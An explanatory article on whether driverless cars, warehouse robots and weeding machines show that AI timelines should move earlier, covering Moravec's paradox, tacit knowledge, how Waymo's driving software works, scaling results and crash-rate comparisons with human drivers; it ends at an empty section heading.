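# Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and weeding machines as evidence about AI timelines

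## Why were driving, warehouse work and weeding thought to be hard for machines?

Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and weeding machines all sense their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out in the physical world, with little or no moment-to-moment control by a person. A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates on public roads. Warehouse robots move goods, and some also take single items out of storage or put them in. A weeding machine drives through a field, tells weeds from crops and kills the weeds, for example with a spray or a blade. Companies now run all three commercially, though each works only within limits.

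Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and weeding machines have become evidence in a debate about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most human jobs. The argument is that informed people expected this kind of physical work to stay out of machines' reach for decades, and machines now do it, so those people misjudged the difficulty and forecasts for the rest of human work should move earlier. The strength of this argument depends largely on why they expected the work to be hard. If engineers removed a general obstacle, other jobs with the same obstacle should become easier to automate too, but if they worked around it separately for each task, their success is weaker evidence about other jobs.

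### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which are easy for people, are often harder for machines than formal reasoning. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and other researchers put it forward in the 1980s. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traced it to the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the programs that controlled the arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level when a person typed in the moves, but no one could yet build a robot that reliably found and moved the pieces.

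Moravec argued that seeing and moving are hard for machines to match because humans and their ancestors have depended on them for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at them. Because everyone has these skills, people don't notice how much they involve. He thought abstract reasoning was easier to match because it is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and people are not very good at it.

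Moravec also tried to measure the gap, using the nerve circuits of the retina to estimate that matching a human retina would take a billion computations per second and matching a whole brain ten trillion. On this scale, the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. The weakest part of the estimate is the extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec later based it on brain volume instead of the number of neurons, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

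Whatever the right figure is, an obstacle of this sort shrinks as computers get cheaper. Moravec reported that robots began to drive long distances at speed in the 1990s, when the computing power available to them rose about a hundredfold. He didn't think the other two jobs were especially far off either. In 1991 he listed weeding a lawn and fetching warehouse stock among the uses of a first generation of general-purpose robots, which he expected in the 2000s. The paradox describes which abilities were hard for machines at the time, and gives no reason to think they would stay hard.

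### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

A philosophical objection was harder to answer. Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that thorough schooling in the theory of the motor car cannot replace a driver's skill. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which a person can use but cannot state.

Economists turned Polanyi's point into a test of what computers could do. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defined a task as routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line is routine, but steering a car through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque are not, because both need visual processing that nobody could then describe as a set of rules.

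Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, gave the argument its best-known example, a left turn across oncoming traffic. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, a newspaper columnist's blog post about Google's self-driving car, reproduces the passage. The driver faces a mass of sights and sounds from oncoming cars, traffic lights, storefronts, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman, and has to estimate each object's position and size and whether it poses a hazard.

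A programmer trying to write down how to drive might begin with "turn if the nearest oncoming car is more than six seconds away". The camera supplies only a grid of brightness values, so the programmer also needs a rule for which patterns of brightness count as a car. The rule must include a car at night, when only its two headlights are visible, and a car half hidden behind a bus, but exclude a photograph of a car on a billboard. Each of these cases needs its own description in terms of brightness values, and drivers cannot supply one because they do not use such descriptions to recognise cars.

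Picking an object out of clutter posed the same problem. Levy and Murnane recalled that a committee warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1964 of coming mass unemployment. Computers could already play a good game of chess, so it was easy to assume that they would soon manage what a four-year-old can do, such as crossing a crowded room to select an apple from a bowl of fruit. That task was still unsolved forty years later. Discussions of AI timelines can repeat the committee's error of inferring from one impressive ability that others will follow.

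*The Second Machine Age* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014) summarised the research as concluding that "driving would remain a human task for the foreseeable future". Levy and Murnane's original wording was more careful. They called the programming problem enormously difficult "at present", made an exception for highly structured situations, and wrote that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do. Still, the blog's author admitted that ten years earlier he too would have thought computers incapable of driving safely in a crowded city. The early doubt about driving was therefore real, but doubt about weeding is much harder to document, and Moravec's list is evidence against it.

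Although cautiously worded, the reasoning also implied that a faster computer would not help if a machine needed rules that nobody could state.

### What the three tasks share, and how they differ

In all three jobs, the scene never repeats exactly. Lighting changes, objects overlap, and no two thistles or crumpled parcels are quite alike. The machine also has very little time to act. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second. A weeder moving at 5 kilometres an hour, with a camera that sees one metre of ground, has about 0.7 seconds before a plant leaves the picture. A robot hand has to correct its grip before the item slips out. Finally, a chess program can examine a bad move and discard it, but these machines cannot undo physical damage such as a collision, a smashed jar or a severed lettuce.

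The tasks differ greatly in how much harm an error can do. A car can kill someone. A warehouse robot that drops an item usually causes a small loss and a delay, although heavy machines that share a floor with workers can injure them. A weeder that misses a weed or destroys a crop plant slightly reduces the grower's yield. A farmer might well be satisfied with a weeder that misses one weed in fifty, but a car must detect pedestrians far more reliably than that before it can be allowed on a street.

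The three tasks also differ in how far people can arrange the surroundings to suit the machine. In a footnote, Autor and colleagues cited a 1960 observation by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon that control of the environment is a substitute for flexibility. A warehouse owner can level the floor, fix the lighting, put a barcode on every shelf and keep people out of the robots' area. A grower can plant in straight rows at a known spacing, but can't control the sun, the dust or which weeds come up. The operator of a self-driving car on a public road controls almost nothing except where and when the car goes.

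Driving also differs from handling parcels or weeds because other people on the road expect certain behaviour. *RoboTruckers*, a draft book chapter on automation in trucking, stresses that drivers have to know when to follow local custom instead of a rule, and attributes some accidents to automated vehicles that followed the rules too closely, for instance by driving at the posted limit.

### Learning from labelled images

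Neural networks got round the rule-writing problem. They are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Autor and colleagues knew of them in 2003, but noted that such software had so far played little part in the spread of computers. Moravec had been harsher in 1991, counting neural networks among several fashions that produced simple showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

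To train a network to recognise objects, people collect many images and label each one, for example as "pedestrian", "cyclist", "maize" or "thistle". The computer stores each image as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. The network's first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero) and passes the output to the next layer, which does the same. After many layers, the network produces a probability for each label.

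At the start the weights are random, so the answers are worthless. The training software scores each answer with a quantity called the loss. A usual formula is

L = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a picture shows a pedestrian and the network gave "pedestrian" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. At 0.9 it would be about 0.1. The software then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and shifts the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

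new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w),

where w is the weight and η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole collection of images, many times. Finally the engineers test the network on labelled images that they kept out of the training, to check that it has picked up something general and has not merely memorised its examples. For a car or a weeder they also need to know where an object is, so people mark its outline or draw a box around it, and the network learns to predict that as well.

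Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The people who label the images only need to recognise one, which Polanyi never doubted they could do. He argued that people can't fully explain how they recognise things, but labelling requires very little explanation.

Economists have disagreed about why this works. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, the Oxford economist Susskind (2018) described the view, adopted by Autor and others, that the machine infers from examples the rules that people follow without knowing it. He argued that the machine often finds its own rules. One of his cases is a Stanford system that used 129,450 past cases to judge from pictures, as accurately as dermatologists, whether skin discolourations were cancerous. Another is Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It won the second game after placing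 a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which experts had long considered an awful move.

The Go example supports Susskind better than the medical one does. AlphaGo plainly departed from human practice, while equal accuracy on skin images doesn't show whether the system and the dermatologists rely on the same features. But Go is unusually easy to learn by trial and error. A later version of the program learned from three days of games against itself, each with a clear winner, whereas a car can't learn to avoid collisions by having them in traffic. Still, if Susskind is right, people's inability to explain how they do a job is a poor guide to whether a machine can do it. That depends on whether someone can gather enough examples or give the machine clear enough feedback.

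### From a demonstration to general use

The claim that machines can now do a task may refer to any of four stages, which a robot that loads dishwashers can illustrate. At the demonstration stage, the robot loads a dishwasher successfully, perhaps after several attempts, in a kitchen that its makers prepared. In supervised use, it works in a customer's home while somebody stands by to intervene. In unsupervised use within set limits, the customer can go out, but the dishwasher must be a certain model and the load must contain only plates and mugs. At the last stage, unsupervised use wherever people do the task, the robot works in any kitchen where a person could do the job.

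A demonstration can look much like the finished product. *RoboTruckers* describes an automated truck that carried 50,000 cans of beer 120 miles across Colorado with a safety driver on board, accompanied by four state patrol cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks. According to *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, Google's early team had to complete ten 100-mile routes around the San Francisco Bay Area, and if the driver touched the wheel or brakes even once, the trip did not count. The team finished in a year and a half. It then had to do the same in any city and any weather, with no second attempts.

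The stages are far apart mainly because of the long tail, the very many situations that are each rare but together common enough to limit reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road and that a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. It will then meet an odd event every 1,000 miles on average. If engineers prepare the car for 1,000 of the 10,000 kinds, the average distance between unfamiliar events rises only to about 1,100 miles. Moravec had noticed the problem by 1985, warning in *Robots That Rove* that a mobile robot is free to roam a diverse world "looking for just the combination that will mess up your plan".

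Learning from labelled images does not remove this difficulty, because an event that occurs once in 10 million miles will appear in few training images or none.

Engineers therefore limit the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. They call these limits the "operational design domain". A car that never drives in snow does not need to handle snow, and a warehouse robot that receives only sealed boxes never has to grip a loose bag of oranges. The limits reduce the number of rare situations a machine must handle but do not eliminate them, since a child can run into the road even on a well-mapped street in clear weather. Conditions can also move outside the limits while the machine is working, for example when rain starts halfway through a journey. The machine or the people running it must then detect the change and bring the machine to a safe stop.

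## How does a car drive itself?

Many times a second, a self-driving car measures its surroundings, works out where it is and what is nearby, predicts what other road users will do, chooses a path and checks that the path is safe. Engineers developed these steps over about forty years, beginning on a road with no traffic.

### From an empty motorway to city streets

In 1984 Ernst Dickmanns, a professor in Munich, bought a five-ton van and fitted it with cameras and computers. Three years later it drove itself along a new stretch of autobahn at 96 kilometres an hour, its top speed. The stretch was free of obstacles, according to *A.3.1 Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, a page on the project's website.

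Computers of the time were too slow to analyse every image from scratch, so Dickmanns's software kept a simple model of the road's curve and the van's motion. It predicted where the lane edges would appear in the next image and used the error to correct the model. A car that steers by camera can use roads that haven't been rebuilt for it. Dickmanns (2024) recalled in *Evolution of the “4-D Approach” to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles* that, after this work, the European research project PROMETHEUS adopted cameras for steering in place of cables buried in the road.

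By 1994 two Mercedes saloons with this kind of software were driving in three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 kilometres an hour, while tracking up to ten other vehicles. A year later one of them drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark and back. *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995* records that it covered more than 1,600 kilometres under computer control, with a longest uninterrupted stretch of about 160. The safety driver still had to trigger each of the 400 or more lane changes, because the car had no rear view, and he watched for distant obstacles at the highest speeds.

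In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert without a driver. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best travelled 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014). In 2005 five of the 23 starters finished a 132-mile course, and a Stanford car called Stanley won in just under seven hours.

The desert race left out much of what makes driving hard. Two hours before the start, each team received a file with 2,935 points marking the route, its width and its speed limits (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006, *Stanley*). When one robot caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so that the faster could pass it like a fixed obstacle. The paper's robot, Stanley, had to find the road surface and avoid obstacles at speed, but it never had to predict what another driver would do. It carried five laser scanners with a range of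 25 metres, two radars and a camera to find the road further ahead, and ran about 30 separate software modules.

DARPA's third contest, in 2007, added moving traffic in a staged town. Six of the 11 teams finished. The winner, Carnegie Mellon's Boss, averaged about 14 miles an hour over roughly 55 miles, according to The Engineer's *Boss wins the race*.

Two mishaps involving MIT's entry, Talos, show that a self-driving car has to predict what other cars will do and keep track of them. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) reported the first, which happened during the race. Talos came up behind Cornell's robot, which had stopped in the road. Talos's software classified the robot as a stationary object, without allowing for the possibility that it might move off, and steered round it. Cornell's robot then started moving again and hit Talos. American Scientist's *Leave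 the Driving to It* (2011) describes the second mishap, which happened in testing. Talos was waiting at a junction for a car with right of way when its sensors briefly lost that car. When the signal returned, the software treated the car as a new arrival that had to wait its turn. Talos pulled out, and the two cars narrowly missed each other.

Google's project, which began in 2009, moved the work to public roads. The team completed its ten test routes in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010) reported that the cars relied on cameras, radar, a laser scanner and map data that people had collected by driving the roads first. A trained person sat in the driver's seat throughout. In 2015, the project gave its first ride on public roads without a trained person in that seat, to a legally blind man in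 Austin, Texas. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. According to Waymo's own timeline, it opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020.

### One left turn, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car is waiting to turn left at a city junction. The light is green but there is no green arrow, so the car has to find a gap in the oncoming traffic. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn. An oncoming car is 40 metres from the point where the paths would cross, and a van behind it is 125 metres from that point. Both are travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb of the side street the Waymo car will turn into. These figures are invented, but the steps below are based on Waymo's descriptions of its system and its published research.

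**Sensing.** Cameras record the colour of the traffic light and whether the van's indicator is flashing. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes:

distance = speed of light × echo time ÷ 2.

Radar sends out radio waves and picks up their reflections. An echo from the van takes about 0.8 millionths of a second. The change in the waves' frequency shows how fast an object is approaching. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, the van's approach raises the frequency by about 7,000 hertz. Radar also works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

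**Locating the car.** Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, enough to identify the wrong lane. The software can reduce the error by matching the lidar's measurements of kerbs, poles and walls to a stored three-dimensional map, and by adding data from the wheels and motion sensors. It then uses the car's position and heading to look up the lane boundaries, stop line, pedestrian crossing and traffic light for its lane on the map. Because these are already stored, the onboard computer has more time to process whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

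**Detecting and tracking.** A neural network combines the three kinds of sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, a heading, a speed and a size. The software must also recognise that the van it detects now is the van it detected a moment ago. The principle is the one Dickmanns used:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),

where K is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the measurement is more trustworthy. At 50 kilometres an hour the van should be 123.6 metres away after a tenth of a second. If the sensors measure 123.2 and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 123.4. If the nearer car hides the van for half a second, the software can keep the prediction running, and so avoid Talos's mistake at the junction. Waymo's network learns how to combine measurements over time, so it need not use this exact formula.

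**Predicting.** The van might go straight on, turn into the side street or slow down to let the car go. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, described a Waymo research model that handles such uncertainty much as a language model handles text. From the road layout, the traffic lights and the last five seconds of movement, it generates the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. Instead of words it picks short movements from a fixed list. The probability of a whole future is a product over time steps:

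P(A₁, …, A_T | S) = P(A₁ | S) × P(A₂ | A₁, S) × … × P(A_T | A₁, …, A_T₋₁, S),

where S is the scene and each A is the set of movements that all eight make in one step. Every step depends on what everyone did in the steps before. The van can therefore brake in a future where the Waymo car pulls out, and keep its speed in a future where the car waits.

Each run of the model can produce a different future. The researchers sampled 64 futures and grouped them into 12 typical paths for each road user, giving each path a probability. At this junction, the van might go straight on in 54 of the 64 futures, turn in seven and brake in three, while the pedestrian might step into the road in 19.

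**Choosing a path.** For their driving tests in simulation, the researchers gave the model a route and had it generate 128 possible paths for the car alone. The software then picked the path with the lowest value of

average distance from the other paths − α × extra progress along the route.

The first part favours what most of the generated paths agree on. The second favours making progress on the journey, and a larger α makes the car more assertive. The rule always selects one complete path rather than averaging several. In a left turn, averaging "go now" and "wait" could leave the car stopped in the oncoming lane. The car follows only the first tenth of a second of the chosen path before the software repeats the whole calculation.

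Here the best path might go between the oncoming car and the van. The oncoming car passes the crossing point after 2.9 seconds. The Waymo car enters the oncoming lane at 3.5 seconds and is clear of it at 7.5, and the van arrives at 9.0. If the pedestrian steps out during the turn, the Waymo car needs room to stop before the crosswalk without blocking the van. If there is no such room, waiting is better.

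**Checking.** A separate part of Waymo's software tests each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can reject it. The turn above leaves a margin of 1.5 seconds. If the van were doing 60 kilometres an hour, it would arrive at 7.5 seconds, just as the car was leaving the van's lane, so the software should reject the path. An error of 10 kilometres an hour in measuring the van's speed can use up the whole margin.

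This last check only compares arrival times, so a programmer could have written it in 2004, when Levy and Murnane chose the left turn as their example. A neural network now supplies the positions and speeds used in the check. People still write rules for self-driving cars, but the rules concern quantities that people can state, such as arrival times.

### From separate modules to large learned models

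Waymo's early software, like Stanley's, consisted of many specialised parts. One model detected pedestrians, and another detected when a light turned green. Engineers can test and repair such parts one at a time. But each part passes on only the information its designers thought to include. If the pedestrian detector outputs only a position and a speed, the planner can't account for a pedestrian who is looking at her phone. Baniodeh and colleagues suspected that a similar loss of information between parts limited the accuracy of their own predictions.

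Tesla and the start-ups Wayve and Waabi have gone furthest in the other direction. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported that they are developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo has experimented with a similar design in a research model called EMMA. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* outlined how EMMA feeds camera images, the car's recent movements and an instruction such as "turn left" into a model based on Google's Gemini, which produces the points that the car should pass through next. A pure end-to-end network need not produce a list of objects along the way, so it may be hard to find out why the car pulled out in front of the van, and the safety check has less information to use.

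Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that lies between the two designs. Its parts exchange long lists of numbers whose meaning the network has learned, so they can pass on details that no designer specified. They also output explicit descriptions of objects and lanes, which the safety check uses. During training, an error in the final path can change the weights in every part, including the parts that process the sensor data.

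A second component, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, a planner that checks only for free space might drive past. This component can prompt the car to turn round instead, but it is too slow to control the steering. The full-size models are too big to run in a car, so engineers train smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

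Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale, but he gave no measurements. Axios also noted that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour its head start. Waymo's change of design is more informative than its criticism of rivals. It replaced a working set of specialised models with a few large ones, built partly on a general-purpose model that Google developed for other uses. Progress in general AI can now improve driving, which it could hardly have done when Stanley ran on 30 modules.

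### Learning from drivers and in simulation

Most of the training starts with imitation. Baniodeh and colleagues used recordings of Waymo's safety drivers at the wheel, covering about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles. The loss is −ln(p), as it is for labelled images, but p is now the probability that the model gave to the movement a road user actually made next. Nobody has to label the movements, because the next few seconds of the recording show them. The recordings also capture nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so each journey supplies examples from many road users.

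A model trained to imitate good drivers still makes small errors, and these can put the car where good drivers seldom are, such as half a metre into the oncoming lane. The recordings it learned from contain few examples of how to recover from there. Testing the model on replayed recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the other vehicles in a recording don't react to what the car does.

Companies therefore also train and test in simulations where the other road users react. If the simulated car pulls out, the van brakes or hits it. The software can then learn by reinforcement, which means it tries many actions, receives rewards or penalties for the results and shifts towards actions that earned more reward. Waymo combines this with a "critic", an AI system that searches records of real journeys for poor driving. The company generates a better way of handling each case, trains on it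 and tests the result in simulation before updating the cars.

The newest simulators generate the sensor data as well. Waymo (2026) introduced one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied set of videos. It produces matching camera images and lidar measurements for scenes such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road. It can also alter a recorded journey, so engineers could rerun the left turn in snow, or check whether the car could safely have gone when it gave way. They can include an event in training as often as they like, even if it happens only once in 10 million miles of driving.

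This is the most direct way yet of dealing with the long tail, but it works only if simulated vans and pedestrians behave like real ones. The evidence that they do comes from the companies themselves. Raquel Urtasun, the founder of Waabi, said that its simulator scored 99.7% for realism in a test Waabi designed, which compares how its software drives in simulation and on the road. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reported that Waymo cites internal benchmarks. Engineers also have to think of an event, or have a model generate it, before the software can practise it. Waymo runs billions of simulated miles but still maintains that no amount of simulation can replace driverless miles on real roads. That view favours Waymo, which has the most experience, but it also fits what is known about the long tail.

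### How driving improves with data and computing

Language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing and data. Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether models of driving do the same. They trained 84 versions of their prediction model, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, on amounts of computing that differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The loss of the best model at each amount followed the formula

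L(C) = a × Cᵇ + L∞,

where C is the amount of computing, a and b are constants found from the data (b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows), and L∞ is a level below which the loss does not fall.

The researchers also calculated that as computing (C) increases, the best number of weights grows in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computing, the best model is about 4.3 times larger and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and used more data. The researchers suggested that this is partly because a model needs many examples to cover uncommon kinds of driving. The smaller size helps because the model has to run on a computer that fits in a car.

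A model with a lower loss predicts better but doesn't necessarily drive better. Several earlier studies had found that models with better prediction scores did not drive better in simulation. Those studies compared models of different designs, while Baniodeh and colleagues kept the design the same and changed only the scale. They put their models in control of a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or got much further or much less far than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as the amount of computation used in training rose.

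This is good evidence that driving improves with the same inputs as other AI abilities, but it doesn't show how much computing would make a car safe. The failure count includes both hesitant left turns and crashes, so nobody can convert it into a crash rate. The formula also implies diminishing returns, because each halving of the avoidable part of the loss requires multiplying the computing by the same factor. The curve had also begun to flatten. This may be because people's behaviour is partly unpredictable, in which case no model could do much better, but the researchers also listed possible causes in their own set-up, such as limited data and the narrow connection to the sensors.

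### Lidar and maps, or cameras alone

Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras and an end-to-end network. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued for years that people drive with their eyes and that roads, signs and signals suit drivers who can see. Cameras are also cheap enough for Tesla to put in every car it sells, so it can collect examples from its customers' driving on far more roads than a taxi fleet covers. Musk also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because when radar and cameras disagree the software has to choose between their readings.

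Waymo replies that better AI cannot make up for missing information. Thirumalai told Axios that when the company trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them removed.

A camera does not measure distance directly, so the software has to infer how far away the van is, for instance from how large it appears. In an example from Dickmanns, a vehicle two metres wide covers 200 pixels of the camera's image at 10 metres and ten pixels at 200 metres. With that camera, the van would cover 16 pixels at 125 metres, and a one-pixel error would change the estimated distance by about 8 metres, or 0.6 seconds of the van's travel. The left turn had only 1.5 seconds to spare. Modern cameras have many more pixels, and a network can compare successive images, so the error in clear weather is now much smaller. Fog and low sun are harder to overcome because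 they remove detail the network needs.

Human drivers prove that vision can be enough for driving at a human standard with a good enough brain, but not that present software is good enough. Dickmanns's cars drove on motorways with cameras alone in the 1990s, but his team afterwards wanted colour, stereo vision and sharper images at long range. Waymo's comparison isn't decisive either, because it concerned visibility rather than crashes, and a network designed for cameras from the start might use them better than Waymo's does when its lidar is removed.

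The dispute over maps has more bearing on AI timelines. Warehouses are easier for robots because people control the environment, and a stored map is a mild form of that control. It leaves the street as it is but gives the car a detailed description before it arrives. To map Tokyo, drivers from a local partner are steering Waymo's cars by hand. Rivals consider such maps unnecessary. Waymo answers that it treats the map as one input among several, and its software also draws its own map of the road as the car moves. Even so, a car that drives well in a city it has already mapped is weaker evidence of general ability than one that drives equally well without a stored map.

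## How much driverless driving is there, and is it safer than human driving?

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It is also the only US operator that publishes how far its cars travel with nobody at the wheel, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Outsiders can therefore calculate Waymo's crash rate but not its rivals'. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. But they account for a tiny share of American driving and haven't yet driven far enough for anyone to know whether they cause fewer deaths.

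### Rides, cars and miles

Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, and aimed to reach a million by the end of 2026. In September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The following month it announced an expansion of nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

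The company says little about how many cars it has in each place. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduced Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars.

California's utilities regulator publishes ride counts that can be used to check progress towards the million. Hubbard (2026) used them in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to calculate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September 2026. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April. Rides had fallen over the summer, when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

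Waymo's roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles gave 357,000 rides a week, or about 24 rides per car per day. If its cars in other states were equally busy, the national total in September was about 600,000 rides a week. Herger's title, phrased as a question, gives a figure of four million rides a month, or some 920,000 a week, which would require about 36 rides per car per day. Both estimates put Waymo below its target in September. On the lower one, which fits the California data better, Waymo needed to increase its weekly rides by almost two-thirds in three months.

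By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in its five longest-running service areas, about 51 million of them since March. At that pace, it drives about 200 million miles a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000. In California, its cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove from July to September.

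Other companies run vehicles with nobody at the wheel. Baidu's Apollo Go in China is the nearest to Waymo in size and reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Zoox, which Amazon owns, began carrying the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car, so those rides were not driverless. It began offering some rides without the employee in January 2026. In freight, Aurora sent trucks between Dallas and Houston with an empty driver's seat in May 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck maker's request.

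### How researchers build a human benchmark

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers by reported crashes per mile makes driverless cars look far worse than they are. US regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and until June 2025 the rule covered almost any physical contact. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. By contrast, the US road safety agency estimates that people don't tell the police about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone.

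Waymo's researchers therefore focus on crashes in which someone was hurt or an airbag inflated. To find out how often human drivers have such crashes, they start with police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved, so the comparable human figure is one per 100 miles. The choice matters because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

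The researchers also adjust the number of injury crashes for those that people did not report. If 32% go unreported, the true number is the police figure divided by 0.68. They make no such adjustment for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags.

The last adjustment is for place. Crashes are more common on dense city streets than in quiet suburbs, and a taxi service spends more of its time on the former. The researchers divide each city into small areas and calculate

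benchmark = Σ (wᵢ × rᵢ),

where wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven in area i and rᵢ is the human crash rate there. Suppose, for illustration, that people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The city average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 4.8. A Waymo rate of 2.8 would then be 42% below the benchmark, although it equals the city average.

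### What the comparisons found

Waymo's researchers published their first comparison with human drivers in a journal in 2024, when the cars had driven 7.1 million miles without a driver. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than the human benchmark and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. A second journal paper, covering 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

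Waymo has since applied the method to 220.6 million miles of driving, up to March 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and 94% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Three months and 51 million miles later, the first two reductions were still 82% and the third was 95%. The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold and the service has moved into new cities.

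The 95% figure is based on only about three serious or fatal Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Chance alone could easily have made Waymo's count one or eight, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if the benchmark is right.

For injuries of any severity there are many more cases, about 180 against an expected 1,020. The main types are as follows.

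| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Left turns at junctions were once a standard example of what computers could not do. Waymo has improved least on front-to-rear crashes, which now make up almost half of its injury crashes. Usually someone else runs into the Waymo, which good driving can only partly prevent.

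Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, because they don't depend on anyone calling the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property damage claims against Waymo were 76% less frequent, and there were no injury claims against it. A larger study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

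### Objections to the comparisons

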